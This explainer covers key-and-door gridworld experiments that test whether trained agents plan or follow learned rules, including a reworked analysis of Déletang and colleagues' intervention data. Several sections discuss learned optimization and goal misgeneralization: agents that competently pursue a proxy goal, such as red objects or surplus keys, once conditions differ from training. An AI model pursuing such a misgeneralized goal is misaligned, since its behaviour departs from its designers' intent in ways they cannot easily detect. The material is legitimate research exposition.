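# Key-and-door tests of causal understanding and learned planning in trained agents

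## The key-and-door task and four ways to solve it

A key-and-door test is an experiment on an agent that has learned to fetch a key, open a door and collect a reward behind it. The agent is usually a computer program that learned by trial and error, though psychologists give animals and people similar problems. The aim is to find out what the agent learned. It may use information about what keys do to decide whether it needs one, or it may just repeat a sequence of moves that earned reward in training. Both kinds of agent behave alike in an ordinary room with a locked door, so experimenters change the room by opening the door in advance, adding useless keys, taking the key away, or changing which key works. The results bear on the wider question in AI research of whether neural networks learn to plan without being programmed to.

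### The room and the reward

A common version of the task is the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, part of a free collection of small test worlds for learning agents. It is a gridworld, a simulated world of square cells in which the agent moves one cell at a time. The key is on the agent's side of a wall, and a green goal square is on the other side, behind a locked door. At each step the agent can turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up an object or "toggle" one. Toggling the door while carrying the key unlocks it. The agent observes a patch of seven by seven cells. For each cell it receives codes for the object's type, colour and state, which show whether a door in view is open, closed or locked.

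An episode is one attempt at the task, and it ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps. Success earns a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), and failure earns nothing. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps earns 0.82, and one that takes 30 earns 0.73. Picking up the key and opening the door earn nothing by themselves. If the door were already open, a ten-step detour for the key would reduce the reward by only 0.09, with no other penalty.

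Other versions of the task differ in ways that affect how to interpret a test. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) describes one where the agent picks up the key just by reaching its cell, and a separate signal indicates whether it has the key. An agent can therefore pick up the key on its way elsewhere, so a count of pickups would overstate how often it sought the key. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind paper whose experiments recur below, uses a room where the door sometimes starts open and sometimes closed, and the key and the agent start in random places.

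### Why success does not reveal the method

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent as a system that keeps an internal state, updates it with each new observation and passes it to a policy, the rule that chooses the next action. In the agents discussed here, a neural network usually stores the policy. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a policy with a high expected sum of rewards.

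In the simplest of the methods that adjust a policy directly, the agent plays out a whole episode and the training program records every action. For each step t the program then changes the network's parameters θ in proportion to

G_t · ∇_θ ln π(A_t | S_t, θ).

Here π(A_t | S_t, θ) is the probability the policy gave to action A_t in situation S_t. The gradient ∇_θ points in the direction that would make that action more probable, and G_t is the return, the total reward from that step onwards (usually with later rewards counting for less). According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the updates raise the probability of actions correlated with high return and lower that of actions correlated with low return.

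The formula does not account for why an action led to reward. Suppose an agent picks up the key, bumps into a wall twice, unlocks the door and reaches the goal. The update strengthens all of these actions, including the bumps. Over many episodes the bumps disappear, because episodes without them are shorter and earn slightly more reward. Fetching the key persists as long as every training door is locked, because episodes without the key earn nothing. Training therefore filters out only behaviour that is useless in the training rooms. Two networks that compute the same actions by different means also earn the same reward, so the reward cannot favour either. A perfect success rate therefore shows little more than that the agent's policy suits its training rooms.

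### What the key does, and what the agent responds to

Two variables describe the causal role of the key. Let L = 1 if the door starts locked and K = 1 if the agent has the key when it gets to the door. The agent can reach the reward if L = 0 or K = 1, so taking the key away prevents it from reaching the reward only when the door is locked. A causal model of the task is information of this kind inside the agent, about what would follow from its actions and from changes to the room.

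The room can work this way without the agent having such a model, and it is hard to tell by watching an agent whether it has one. A different experiment by Déletang and colleagues illustrates this difficulty. They built a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm and a floor of either grass or sand. Agent A trained only in mazes where the floor type always matched the pill's side, while agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and side. In matched mazes with the pill on the left, each agent went left 99.6% of the time, so both appeared to be following the pill.

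The experimenters then placed the pill on a side chosen independently of the floor. This is an intervention, written do(X = x), in which the experimenter sets a variable X to the value x rather than observing cases where it already has that value. In a causal model, the intervention replaces the equation that normally determines X with the constant x, so X no longer depends on the variables that usually influence it. With the pill set on the left, agent B still went left 99.6% of the time, while agent A did so 53.6% of the time.

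The two figures for agent A come from two different averages over the same behaviour. Write T for the arm the agent picks, R for the side of the pill and F for the floor. The observed figure is

P(T = left | R = left) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f | R = left),

and the figure under intervention is

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f).

The two sums differ only in how they weight the floors. In the first, nearly all the weight falls on the floor that goes with a left-hand pill, so an agent that follows the floor looks as if it follows the pill. In the second, each floor is weighted by its ordinary frequency, about one half, so an agent that follows the floor goes left about half the time. The results with the pill set on the right confirm this. Agent A went right in 47.3% of those runs and left in the other 52.7%, so moving the pill from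 one arm to the other changed how often it went left by less than one percentage point. Setting the floor type determined agent A's choice in about 99% of runs, while agent B's choice stayed near an even split.

Agent A learned by acting, which is a form of intervention. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent without a description of its environment has to set its actions itself to get samples of what they cause. But agent A could only intervene on its own movements. It could not move the pill or change the floor, so nothing it did in its training mazes could have separated the two. An agent that trains only with locked doors has the same problem. Its early failures without the key are good evidence that a locked door needs one, but they provide no evidence about open doors. In both setups, the experimenter has to supply the cases that the agent cannot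 produce itself.

Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that their maze is an easy case, because anyone can see that the agent is probably relying on the floor. In general, an intervention can show that an agent ignores the intended feature well before anyone works out which feature it uses instead.

### What counts as planning

An agent can respond to the right feature without planning, as a thermostat does when it responds to temperature. The definition of planning used here comes from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025). It requires that the agent form plans (sequences of possible future actions), that it evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and that the plans influence what it does.

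In the key room, an agent that meets these conditions would represent something like "get the key, then go through the door" and "go straight through the door", predict that the second fails if the door is locked, and act on that prediction. The third condition is easy to overlook. A network might correctly predict that the locked door will not open, but choose its actions using a part of the computation that ignores this prediction.

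Some agents plan because programmers gave them a search procedure. For example, MuZero, a game-playing system, searches through possible moves using a learned model of the game. In learned planning, a network acquires planning during training although nobody programmed a planning procedure into it. Bush and colleagues wrote their definition for this case, so it requires only that the agent predict consequences somehow, without requiring a separate model identifiable in the code. They also reported evidence of learned planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

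Interest in learned planning comes partly from safety research. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argued that training could produce a network that is itself an optimizer, meaning a system that searches internally through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective it represents. Training selects the network for scoring well on the programmers' objective, so the network's own objective only has to agree with that one on the training cases. The paper's toy example is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate very capably to the red objects. Researchers now call this goal misgeneralization, where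 in new situations an agent competently pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training.

Planning makes such an error worse. An agent with a fixed routine and the wrong target mostly fails when the room changes, but one that plans can find new ways to reach that target, including ways nobody saw in training. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought that the machine-learning systems of the day did not produce dangerous optimizers of this sort, but they left open whether later systems would.

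They also claimed that being an optimizer is a property of a system's internal structure, which is a problem for any test that only observes behaviour. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, because a human did the searching when designing it. If they are right, watching an agent pass key tests is never a direct observation of planning, however many it passes. Key tests can still provide evidence against particular explanations of an agent's success, if someone first states those explanations and what each one predicts.

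### Four policies

At least four kinds of policy succeed in a room with one key and a locked door.

A fixed routine always fetches the key and then goes to the door. Unlike a memorised sequence of moves, it can work when the key is in a new place, but it does not depend on whether the door is locked. If every door in training is locked, this routine is enough, so training does not favour anything more complicated.

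An agent with a conditional rule fetches the key when the door looks closed and otherwise skips it. To learn this rule, the agent needs to train in rooms with open doors and rooms with closed ones. When the door is open, the agent earns slightly more reward by skipping the detour for the key, and the updates gradually link the door's appearance to the choice of whether to fetch the key. The network never has to compute what would happen at the door.

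A key-seeker pursues keys for their own sake. One way to produce a key-seeker is to reward the agent for picking up keys. Programmers often add smaller rewards along the way because a single reward at the end of a long episode is hard to find by chance. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) adds them to a variant of the task, giving 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door and 1 for reaching the goal, with tiny extra amounts for each step towards the current target. An agent that takes the key and never gets to the door keeps its 0.2. These rewards were meant to speed up learning, and a policy that learns from them may still treat the key as a means to an end. A key-seeker can also arise without a reward for keys. If every reward in training came after the agent got a key, then "get keys" is a goal that fits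 the training, just as "reach something red" fits the mazes with red doors.

A planner uses a causal model of the task to predict whether it can reach the reward without the key, and fetches the key if it predicts that it can't.

These four are idealisations, and a real network might combine them, for instance by using a conditional rule in familiar rooms along with some crude prediction. The categories can also overlap, because "key-seeker" describes what an agent pursues and "planner" describes how it decides. An agent could in principle plan routes to keys it has no use for. In the table, "planner" means an agent that plans to reach the reward behind the door.

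| Policy | The door is open from the start | There are more keys than locked doors | The key disappears midway and reappears in the room | A different key now works, and the agent observes this only at the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed routine | Fetches the key anyway | Takes one key and goes to the door | Carries on to the door and gets stuck | Fetches the old key |
| Conditional rule | Skips the key | Takes one key, or several if the rule depends only on the door | Goes back if the rule covers empty hands, otherwise gets stuck | Fetches the old key |
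| Key-seeker | Fetches the key anyway | Keeps collecting keys | Goes back for the key | Goes after keys as before, whichever one works |
| Planner | Skips the key | Takes one key and goes to the door | Goes back for the key | Fetches the new key on the first attempt |

The predictions depend on details of the room. A planner skips the key when the door is open only because fetching it takes extra steps. If the key lies directly on the planner's path, picking it up may add almost no steps, and the first column then doesn't distinguish between the solutions. The second column is uncertain for the conditional rule because "fetch a key when the door looks closed" doesn't specify what to do when the agent already holds one key and sees another, a situation that never arose in training rooms with a single key.

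An agent can behave as if it keeps track of the key without doing so, which complicates the column on the missing key. *Breaking Habits* (2025) gives an example in a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, with the key at the near end and the door at the far end. The agent observes its position and whether it has the key. In training it always starts at cell 2, goes back for the key and then walks to the door. It therefore always has the key when it is at cell 3 or beyond, so the policy can rely on position there and ignore the signal about possession. If such an agent starts at cell 6 without the key, it tries to open the door. Any of the four policies could contain a shortcut like this, and even a planner would then evaluate its plans on the false premise that it has the key. An agent may therefore fail in this column because it doesn't keep track of the key, even if the rest of its planning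 is intact.

### Telling the conditional rule from the planner

The hardest pair to tell apart is the conditional rule and the planner. Opening the door in advance does not do it. Both policies skip the key when the door is open and fetch it when the door is closed, and repeating the test a thousand times produces a thousand results that both of them predict. In terms of probability, an experimenter who starts with some odds on planner against rule should multiply them by

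P(agent skips the key | planner) ÷ P(agent skips the key | conditional rule),

which is 1 or very near it, so the odds stay where they were. The open door does separate both of these policies from the fixed routine and the key-seeker. It was enough for Déletang and colleagues to distinguish an agent that had trained with open and closed doors from one that had trained with closed doors only.

For the last column, suppose that a red key opened the door throughout training and a blue key did nothing. The experimenter swaps their functions, puts the agent beside the door, and lets it try each key there, with no reward to collect. The agent then returns to its usual starting place, with both keys at equal distances and the door closed again. Everything looks as it did in training, so the conditional rule, which takes the door and the keys as input, still chooses the red key. That would change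 only if the agent went for the blue key by chance and earned reward for it, probably many times. The planner's choice depends on a prediction about which key opens the door. Once trying the keys has changed that prediction, the planner evaluates both plans differently and goes for the blue key, although doing so has never earned it a reward.

If a planner would take the blue key 95% of the time and an agent following a conditional rule would take it 5% of the time, one choice of the blue key multiplies the odds in favor of planning by 19. The choice is weaker evidence against the possibility that the odd experience at the door confused the agent and it chose at random. A random chooser takes the blue key half the time, so the factor is only 1.9. Repeating the test helps here, although it did not help with the open door, but each trial must be a first attempt because reward from earlier attempts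 could train a new habit. This is easy in a simulator, where the experimenter can reset the agent to the moment after the demonstration and run it again in another room.

The test works only under two conditions. First, the agent must be able to retain what happened at the door. If the experimenter freezes the network's parameters and also wipes its memory between the demonstration and the test, a planner will go for the red key like the other agents. Second, the agent must not have been trained on many rooms where the working key changes. *EvoBelief* (2026), which is about agents built on language models, has a room where a red key matches the door's colour but never works, a blue key opens the door for the first twenty episodes, and a green key opens it after that, without any announcement. An agent trained with rewards on thousands of rooms like that one could learn the rule "fetch whichever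 key worked last". This is still a conditional rule, only with a longer condition, but the agent would go for the blue key on the first attempt, just as a planner would.

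## Comparing behaviour with the door open and the door closed

Opening the door in advance shows whether an agent takes the door into account at all, but it can't separate a conditional rule from a planner. Déletang and colleagues ran this test in 2021 on two networks, tiny by current standards, that had learned the key-and-door task. The experiment is the last of six in their paper. It is worth working through in full because the paper includes enough numbers for a reader to redo the analysis, and one part of the analysis does not hold up.

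### The two agents and the two diagrams

The room is the one described earlier, where the key and the agent start in random places and the door starts either open or closed. Agent A trained on all of these arrangements, and agent B only in rooms with a closed door. (The agents in the T-shaped maze had the same letters but were different networks.)

Both agents have the same architecture. Three convolutional layers process the grid much like an image, and a recurrent layer of 128 units carries information from one step to the next, so either agent can in principle remember earlier parts of the episode. The final layer gives each move a probability and the agent samples from these probabilities, so the same agent can behave differently in two runs of the same room.

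The analysis uses three variables. D is the initial state of the door, K is whether the agent picks up the key, and R is 1 if the agent collects the reward and 0 if it doesn't. The experimenters drew two causal diagrams, in which an arrow means that one variable influences another. One diagram contains the path D → K → R, where the door's state influences whether the agent takes the key, which in turn influences whether it gets the reward. The other diagram lacks this path because the agent takes the key whether the door is open or closed.

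The arrow from K to R depends mostly on the room, since no agent can pass a closed door without the key. The two diagrams differ in the arrow from D to K, which depends on the agent.

### What the agents did

The experimenters recorded many runs, estimated probabilities from them and used these to answer a series of queries. In the table, y means the agent took the key and n means it did not.

| Query | In words | Agent A | Agent B |
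|---|---|---|---|
| P(R=1) | Success overall | 0.977 | 0.991 |
| P(R=1 \| K=y) | Success in runs where the agent took the key | 0.974 | 0.993 |
| P(R=1 \| K=n) | Success in runs where it did not | 0.989 | 0.445 |
| P(R=1 \| do(K=y)) | Success if the experimenter sets K to "taken" | 0.979 | 0.993 |
| P(R=1 \| do(K=n)) | Success if the experimenter sets K to "not taken" | 0.497 | 0.334 |
| P(K=y \| do(D=closed)) | Takes the key when the door is closed | 0.998 | 0.998 |
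| P(K=y \| do(D=open)) | Takes the key when the door is open | 0.513 | 0.996 |
| P(R=1 \| D=closed) | Success with the door closed | 0.960 | 0.988 |
| P(R=1 \| D=open) | Success with the door open | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| f(D=closed) | Pathway formula, door closed | 0.978 | 0.992 |
| f(D=open) | Pathway formula, door open | 0.744 | 0.991 |

With the door closed, both agents took the key in 99.8% of runs. With the door open, agent A took it in 51.3% of runs and agent B in 99.6%. Only A's behaviour changed much, so the diagram with the D → K → R path fits A and the other diagram fits B.

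However, A still took an unneeded key 51.3% of the time, although the paper introduces it as an agent that appears to pick up the key only if the door is closed. Some of these pickups may have been accidental, since agents in these gridworlds interact with objects by pushing them or walking over them, and the key may sometimes have been in A's way. A language-model agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also picked up keys for no apparent reason, in 17% of runs in rooms that had no door.

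Another possible reason is that agent A had little incentive to stop during training. The *Door Key* reward described earlier differs from the one used in this room, but it gives a sense of scale. In *Door Key*, a ten-step detour lowers the reward by 0.09. If half the training rooms have open doors and the agent makes the detour in half of those, it loses an average of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.09, or about 0.02 per episode. An agent that never opened closed doors would lose far more, so training would correct that error much sooner than the unnecessary detours.

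The experimenters could have used their existing simulator to distinguish between these explanations. They could have grouped A's open-door runs by how far the key lay from the shortest route to the reward. If A picked up only keys on its route, it was almost perfect at skipping unneeded keys, and the 51.3% reflects the layout of the rooms. If A also made long detours, it had only partly learned to respond to the door. The paper reports neither key positions nor step counts, so it is also unclear whether A's sensitivity to the door saved any time. It did not make A more successful than B, which did as well with the door open and slightly better with it closed.

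The rows on success without the key show why the experimenters needed interventions. In ordinary runs, A skipped the key almost only when the door was open and it didn't need one. Comparing its success rates without the key (0.989) and with it (0.974) therefore makes the key look useless. When the experimenters set K to "not taken" in every room, including those with closed doors, A's success rate fell to 0.497.

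### Working the pathway formula

Déletang and colleagues wanted a single number for the influence of the door on reward by way of the key. For each door state d they computed

f(D=d) = P(R=1 | do(K=y)) · P(K=y | do(D=d)) + P(R=1 | do(K=n)) · P(K=n | do(D=d)).

In words, the formula takes the agent's chance of having the key at a door of type d, and multiplies it by the success rate that goes with having the key. It then adds the same product for not having the key. They called the result a nested potential response, and they measured the pathway by the difference f(D=closed) − f(D=open). Because the chances of taking and not taking the key add up to 1, the difference simplifies to a product of two effects:

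[P(R=1 | do(K=y)) − P(R=1 | do(K=n))] × [P(K=y | do(D=closed)) − P(K=y | do(D=open))].

For agent A this gives (0.979 − 0.497) × (0.998 − 0.513) = 0.482 × 0.485 = 0.234. For agent B it gives (0.993 − 0.334) × (0.998 − 0.996), which is about 0.001. The experimenters concluded that A uses the path from door to key to reward, while B uses only the link from key to reward.

With the door closed, the formula gives 0.978 for A, fairly close to A's measured success rate of 0.960. With the door open, it gives 0.744, but A's measured rate is 0.995.

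Closing the door affects reward both by blocking the agent's path and by prompting it to fetch the key. A formula for the effect through the key alone need not match the combined effect exactly, but it must keep the path either clear or blocked throughout. This formula doesn't, because it averages the success rates with and without the key over open and closed rooms together. That would be correct if the key made the same difference to success in both kinds of room, but here success depends entirely on the key when the door is closed and not at all when it is open.

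### Separating the two door states

Déletang and colleagues do not report the effect of the key separately for each door state, but their table contains enough information to estimate it. The calculation below is that estimate, not a result from their paper.

A's success rates suggest that the door was open in about half of the rooms. A succeeded in 96.0% of closed rooms, 99.5% of open rooms and 97.7% of all rooms. If p is the proportion of open rooms, then 0.960 + 0.035p = 0.977, so p is about 0.49. The success rates are rounded, so this value is approximate.

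With the door closed, an agent can't succeed without the key, so that success rate is 0. A's closed-door success rate with the key was about 0.960 ÷ 0.998 = 0.962. A's average success rate with the key across closed and open rooms is 0.979, so its open-door rate must be 0.996. Its average without the key is 0.497, so its open-door rate without the key must be 0.994.

| Agent A, reconstructed | Door closed | Door open |
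|---|---|---|
| Success with the key | 0.962 | 0.996 |
| Success without the key | 0 | 0.994 |
| Effect of having the key | 0.962 | 0.002 |
| Effect of the key × change in key-taking (0.485) | 0.467 | 0.001 |

A took the key in 51.3% of open rooms, so its success rate there should be 0.513 × 0.996 + 0.487 × 0.994 = 0.995, which matches the measured value. The paper's figure of 0.234 is the average of a large effect (0.467) and almost none (0.001), so it doesn't describe what happens whether the door is open or closed.

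If A took the key no more often with the door closed than with it open, closing the door would cut its success from 0.995 to 0.513 × 0.962, or about 0.49. A instead fetches the key nearly every time the door is closed, and its success is 0.960. Fetching the key more often therefore raises A's success by about 47 percentage points in closed rooms, but it would add almost nothing in open rooms.

The paper's qualitative conclusion still holds, because A's key-taking depends on the door and B's doesn't. But the rates of 51.3% and 99.6% already show this, and multiplying by the averaged effect of the key only makes the result harder to read.

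### Agent B without the key

When the experimenters set K to "not taken", B succeeded in 33.4% of cases and A in 49.7%. If doors are open half the time, no agent can do better than about 50% without the key. A nearly reaches that limit. B reaches only two thirds of it, which suggests that it fails to walk through the door in a third of open rooms, perhaps because it keeps looking for the key or waits where the key used to be. This would mean that B's routine depends on having the key even when the room doesn't require one.

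The figure may rest on a single run, because B almost never went without the key. The estimate also uses a flat prior, which in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data before the rate is computed. With s successes in n runs, the estimate is (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

The paper doesn't give the number of runs for this experiment, but several of its other experiments used 1,000. If this one did too, with 500 runs for each door state, the estimate would be 501 ÷ 502 = 0.998 if B took the key in all 500 closed rooms, and 500 ÷ 502 = 0.996 if it took the key in 499 of the 500 open rooms. Both figures match the table. That would leave one open-door run without the key. If B succeeded in that run, its estimated success without the key in open rooms would be (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2), or two thirds. Half of that is 0.333, almost exactly the reported 0.334.

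The observational figure of 0.445 is consistent with the same explanation. With estimated chances of going keyless of 0.4% in open rooms and 0.2% in closed ones, two thirds of keyless cases would have an open door, and two thirds of those would succeed, which gives 0.444. This is also arithmetic on the published table, and the matches don't prove that the data contained only one such run. But if it did, B succeeded the only time it was seen at an open door without the key, and the apparent one-third failure rate comes entirely from the prior. Running B in several hundred open rooms with the key removed would be an easy way to check.

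Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not quantify the uncertainty in their models, and they recommend confidence intervals for future work. The omission matters little for the main comparison, because with 500 open-door runs, the 95% interval around A's 51.3% would run from about 47% to 56%, far below B's 99.6%.

A more serious limitation is that the comparison includes only one network per training method. A thousand runs of agent A give a good estimate of what agent A does, but A is only one example of what training with open and closed doors produces. If the experimenters had trained ten more networks in the same way with different random starting parameters, some might have taken the unneeded key in 10% of open rooms and others in 90%. Nobody can tell from this experiment whether 51.3% is typical. B's behaviour is probably typical, because nothing in its training could have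 taught it to skip a key.

### The objection from training on both door states

The main objection to drawing strong conclusions from A's behaviour is that training rewarded A for it. A trained with both open and closed doors, which is enough for an agent to learn a conditional rule. Skipping the key when the door was open also increased the value of A's reward, because rewards in these experiments count for less the later they arrive.

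When the experimenters set D to "open", A sees a kind of room it saw throughout training. The simulator already chose door states at random, so setting the door by hand should give the same result as waiting for an open one to come up. The test shows that the door's state affects A's choice, but it doesn't put A in any situation where a conditional rule would fail.

Another experiment in the paper illustrates a more informative intervention. Two agents, one red and one blue, step left or right together in a corridor. One leads and the other copies it, apart from a random move 10% of the time. Watching them leaves the probability that blue is the leader at 0.5. But if the experimenter forces red to step left and blue steps right anyway, that probability rises to 0.823. Déletang and colleagues conclude that an experimenter has to choose manipulations for which the competing hypotheses predict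 different observations. Opening the door doesn't distinguish a conditional rule from a planner, because both would behave the same way.

The paper never claims that A plans. It asks the experimenter to determine whether the agent is sensitive to the state of the door, and A is. If anything, the 51.3% is slight evidence against A being a competent planner, since a planner that correctly predicted it could walk through an open door would not go out of its way for a key. It is equally strong evidence against a well-learned conditional rule. The most natural reading is that A had partly learned such a rule when training ended, though accidental pickups could make a better agent look the same.

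### Whether B's behaviour shows ignorance

Agent B fetched the key in 99.6% of open rooms. It had begun every training episode in front of a closed door, so it had no opportunity to learn that an open one needs no key. The result therefore doesn't show that B failed to learn what the key is for.

*Explore-Go* (2024), a paper on how agents generalise, defines a state as reachable if some policy has a non-zero chance of encountering it during training, and unreachable otherwise. For B, a room with an open door and the key still on the floor was unreachable, because only the key could open the door. A room with an open door and the key already taken was probably reachable, since B would have encountered it every time it unlocked a door. This would explain why B succeeded in 99.5% of open rooms. It started in an unfamiliar situation, but taking the key as usual put it back in a familiar one.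 *Explore-Go* excludes such cases from its definitions by assuming that an agent starting a test in an unreachable state meets only unreachable states afterwards.

B may not have been able to tell an open door from a closed one. If the network receives an open door as a separate symbol on the grid, and this symbol never appeared at the start of an episode, then B had little or no training in how to respond to it at that point. When an input is always zero, the weights that multiply it are never updated and keep their random starting values.

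Even a planner might behave as B did. Suppose an agent knows that closed doors need keys and, at the start of an episode, sees a kind of door it has never met. It gives a probability u that this door also needs the key. If the door doesn't need the key, fetching it first adds d unnecessary steps. If the door does need it, an agent that goes straight there has to walk back for the key, and takes r more steps than if it had fetched the key first. Going straight to the door is better on average only if u × r is less than (1 − u) × d, so u must be below d ÷ (d + r). If d is 10 and r is 20, u must be below one third. An agent that has only ever seen doors that need keys might reasonably put it higher. So B's behaviour fits a fixed routine or a key-seeker, but also a cautious planner that has never had the chance to find out about open doors.

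People seem to cope much better with this kind of change. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took agents trained on 17 Atari games and tested them on about 30 variations, most of them simpler than the originals. In *Freeway*, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and one variation stops all the cars. Every type of agent scored significantly worse on the variations overall. The researchers also had 128 people each practise one game for 10 to 15 minutes and then play a variation of it. The people adapted far better than the agents.

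The stopped cars in *Freeway* closely parallel B's open door, since in both cases the experimenter removes an obstacle that the agent has never been without. The people hadn't seen the easier game either, so gaps in training are a weaker excuse for the agents. But people already knew that a stationary car won't run over a chicken, and they had walked through open doors all their lives, while B had only ever seen one kind of room. The comparison shows that the agents lack something people have, but not whether it is the ability to plan or just a wider range of experience to plan with.

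B also differs from the Atari agents in that its score did not fall. It still collected the reward in the easier room, but did some unnecessary work first. An experimenter who looked only at success rates would have concluded that B had generalised perfectly, and the paper does describe both policies as generalising.

### Withholding door states from training

Neither result is informative, because agent A succeeded after too much relevant training and agent B failed after too little. An obvious remedy is to train an agent on open and closed doors but withhold the specific case used in the test.

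The experimenter could train an agent on two versions of the key room, one with a closed door and a key, and one with an open door and no key. The agent would learn that it can walk through open doors and that closed doors need a key. It would never see an open door and a key together, so it would never earn a reward for leaving a key behind. The experimenter would then test the agent in a room with both an open door and a key.

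A planner should ignore the key in the test room, because it can predict from what it already knows that the open door will let it through. But two different conditional rules also fit this training. A network that learned "fetch the key if the door is closed" would ignore the key too, while one that learned "fetch the key if there is one" would go for it. If networks with conditional rules learned one or the other equally often, and planners ignored the key 95% of the time, then seeing a network ignore the key would multiply the odds in favour of planning by 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or 1.9. Running the same network again would add very little, because a network with a conditional rule would follow the same rule each time, so the experimenter would need to train new networks. Ten independent networks that all ignored the key would multiply the odds by about 600, but only if the even split is right. If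 training favours the rule about the door, perhaps because the door is easier for the network to detect, the factor falls towards 1.

No later study appears to have rerun the key-door experiment with door states withheld in this way. In another experiment, where the agent only has to reach a reward in a square room, Déletang and colleagues withheld reward positions from one agent's training. The first agent trained with the reward anywhere in the room, and the second only with the reward in the southern quarter. When the experimenters moved the reward, the first agent reached it at least 98.5% of the time wherever it was. The second succeeded in 98.6% of runs with the reward in the south, 71.1% in the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north. The second agent sometimes failed to extend even a very simple skill to nearby cases, and the same limitation could explain a failure in a room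 with an unfamiliar combination of door and key.

The Obelisk Team at the Astera Institute came closest to the remedy in *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks* (2025). Their gridworld contains zombies that hurt the agent, "angels" that kill zombies on contact, and blocks that the agent can dig away using another, single-use block. In the test task, the agent starts among zombies next to two closed rooms, each with one diggable block as its door. One room holds angels and the other a cow, which is only a distraction. The agent could use its only digging block to kill one zombie, but the best solution is to open the angels' door and let the angels kill all the zombies. Training could include these elements individually and in partial combinations, but never in the full combination that the solution depends on.

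Before acting, the agent makes three simulated attempts at the task, using a separate network trained to predict what happens next. It remembers these attempts and then gets one real attempt of 30 steps. On the withheld task, agents scored better in the real attempt than in the first simulated one, and the gap widened over training. This is better evidence of planning than A's behaviour at the open door, because no training task rewarded the full solution and the agent evidently used what it learned from simulation.

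However, agents still scored well below the maximum of 8 points. Only the last attempt counted towards an agent's score, so it had no incentive to do well in the first, and scores on the first attempt fell as training went on. The gap between the first and last attempts may therefore exaggerate how much simulation helped. More importantly for the question of learned planning, the researchers built the agent to simulate three attempts and then act. The network learned how to use this procedure but did not have to invent it. Agents A and B had no such procedure, so if either had passed a test like this, the planning would have had to come from training.

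Other researchers have hidden from the agent how the door works. In the OpenLock task, the agent faces a door and seven levers and must find by trial and error which levers open the door, and in what order. It then moves to a room with different levers, where the underlying causal pattern may be the same. According to *Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026), the original 2018 study found that people transferred the pattern after little exposure, while reinforcement-learning agents failed to do so even after extensive training. *Theory-based Causal Transfer* (2019) used an agent that learns causal structures and passes them to a planner, but again the programmers supplied the planner.

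When the mechanism is hidden, the agent has to experiment to learn how the levers work. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), agents faced new causal structures and normally had a phase in which they could intervene to find out how things worked. Removing this phase from both training and testing made the agents do much worse, and letting them watch without intervening helped only a little. An agent that fails in a new OpenLock room may therefore have explored badly, even if it could have planned well once it knew the mechanism. The open door avoids this problem, as long as the agent can see that it is open and has learned what that means.

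To train an agent that doesn't waste time on keys, one would include the withheld cases in training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, compare an intended goal with a proxy, a different goal that leads to the same behaviour in most training situations. They call a situation non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. If the intended goal is "reach the reward" and the proxy is "reach the reward with the key in hand", closed rooms are non-distinguishing. Open rooms distinguish between the two goals whenever the key lies off the direct route, but B's training contained no such rooms.

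They prove that if such situations make up a small enough share of training, a policy that pursues the proxy can still come within a given margin ε of the best possible average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a share of at most ε is small enough, because the policy can lose at most 1 in each of these situations. In the key room it loses much less, because pursuing the proxy only adds a detour. This is why A could train with perhaps half its doors open and still pick up so many useless keys.

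Their remedy uses regret, which is how much worse an agent does than the best possible policy. During training, a second program searches for situations where the agent's regret is high and presents more of them. For an agent that always fetches the key, these would be rooms with an open door and a key far out of the way. In their gridworld experiments, agents trained by such methods pursued the proxy less often than agents trained on randomly sampled situations, although some still did. The same training would probably have made A skip more keys. However, the open door would no longer have been a useful test, because A would have had even more practice with it.

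## Giving the agent keys it does not need

An experimenter can give the agent one useless key by opening the door in advance, or keep the doors locked and add more keys than the agent can use. The second approach tests whether the agent stops collecting keys once it has enough. Researchers have tried both approaches on small trained networks and have tested a language model with a useless key. All of these agents sometimes went after keys they did not need, but it is much harder to determine why.

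### Barnett's game of keys and chests

Matthew Barnett proposed the best-known version of the surplus-key test in 2019, and *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) implemented it. An agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up a key by entering the key's cell, and it can carry any number of keys. Any key opens any chest, and opening a chest uses up the key. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for picking up keys.

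In a maze with k keys and c chests, an agent can open at most min(k, c) chests. Barnett suggested training the agent in mazes where chests greatly outnumber keys. There, every extra key lets the agent open one more chest, and it will usually pass a chest on its way to the next key, so an agent that tries to get every key does very well. The experimenter then reverses the ratio, which makes any keys beyond c worthless. Barnett expected the agent to keep collecting them anyway. He compared this to people's appetite for calories, which evolved when calories were scarce, though they are now plentiful.

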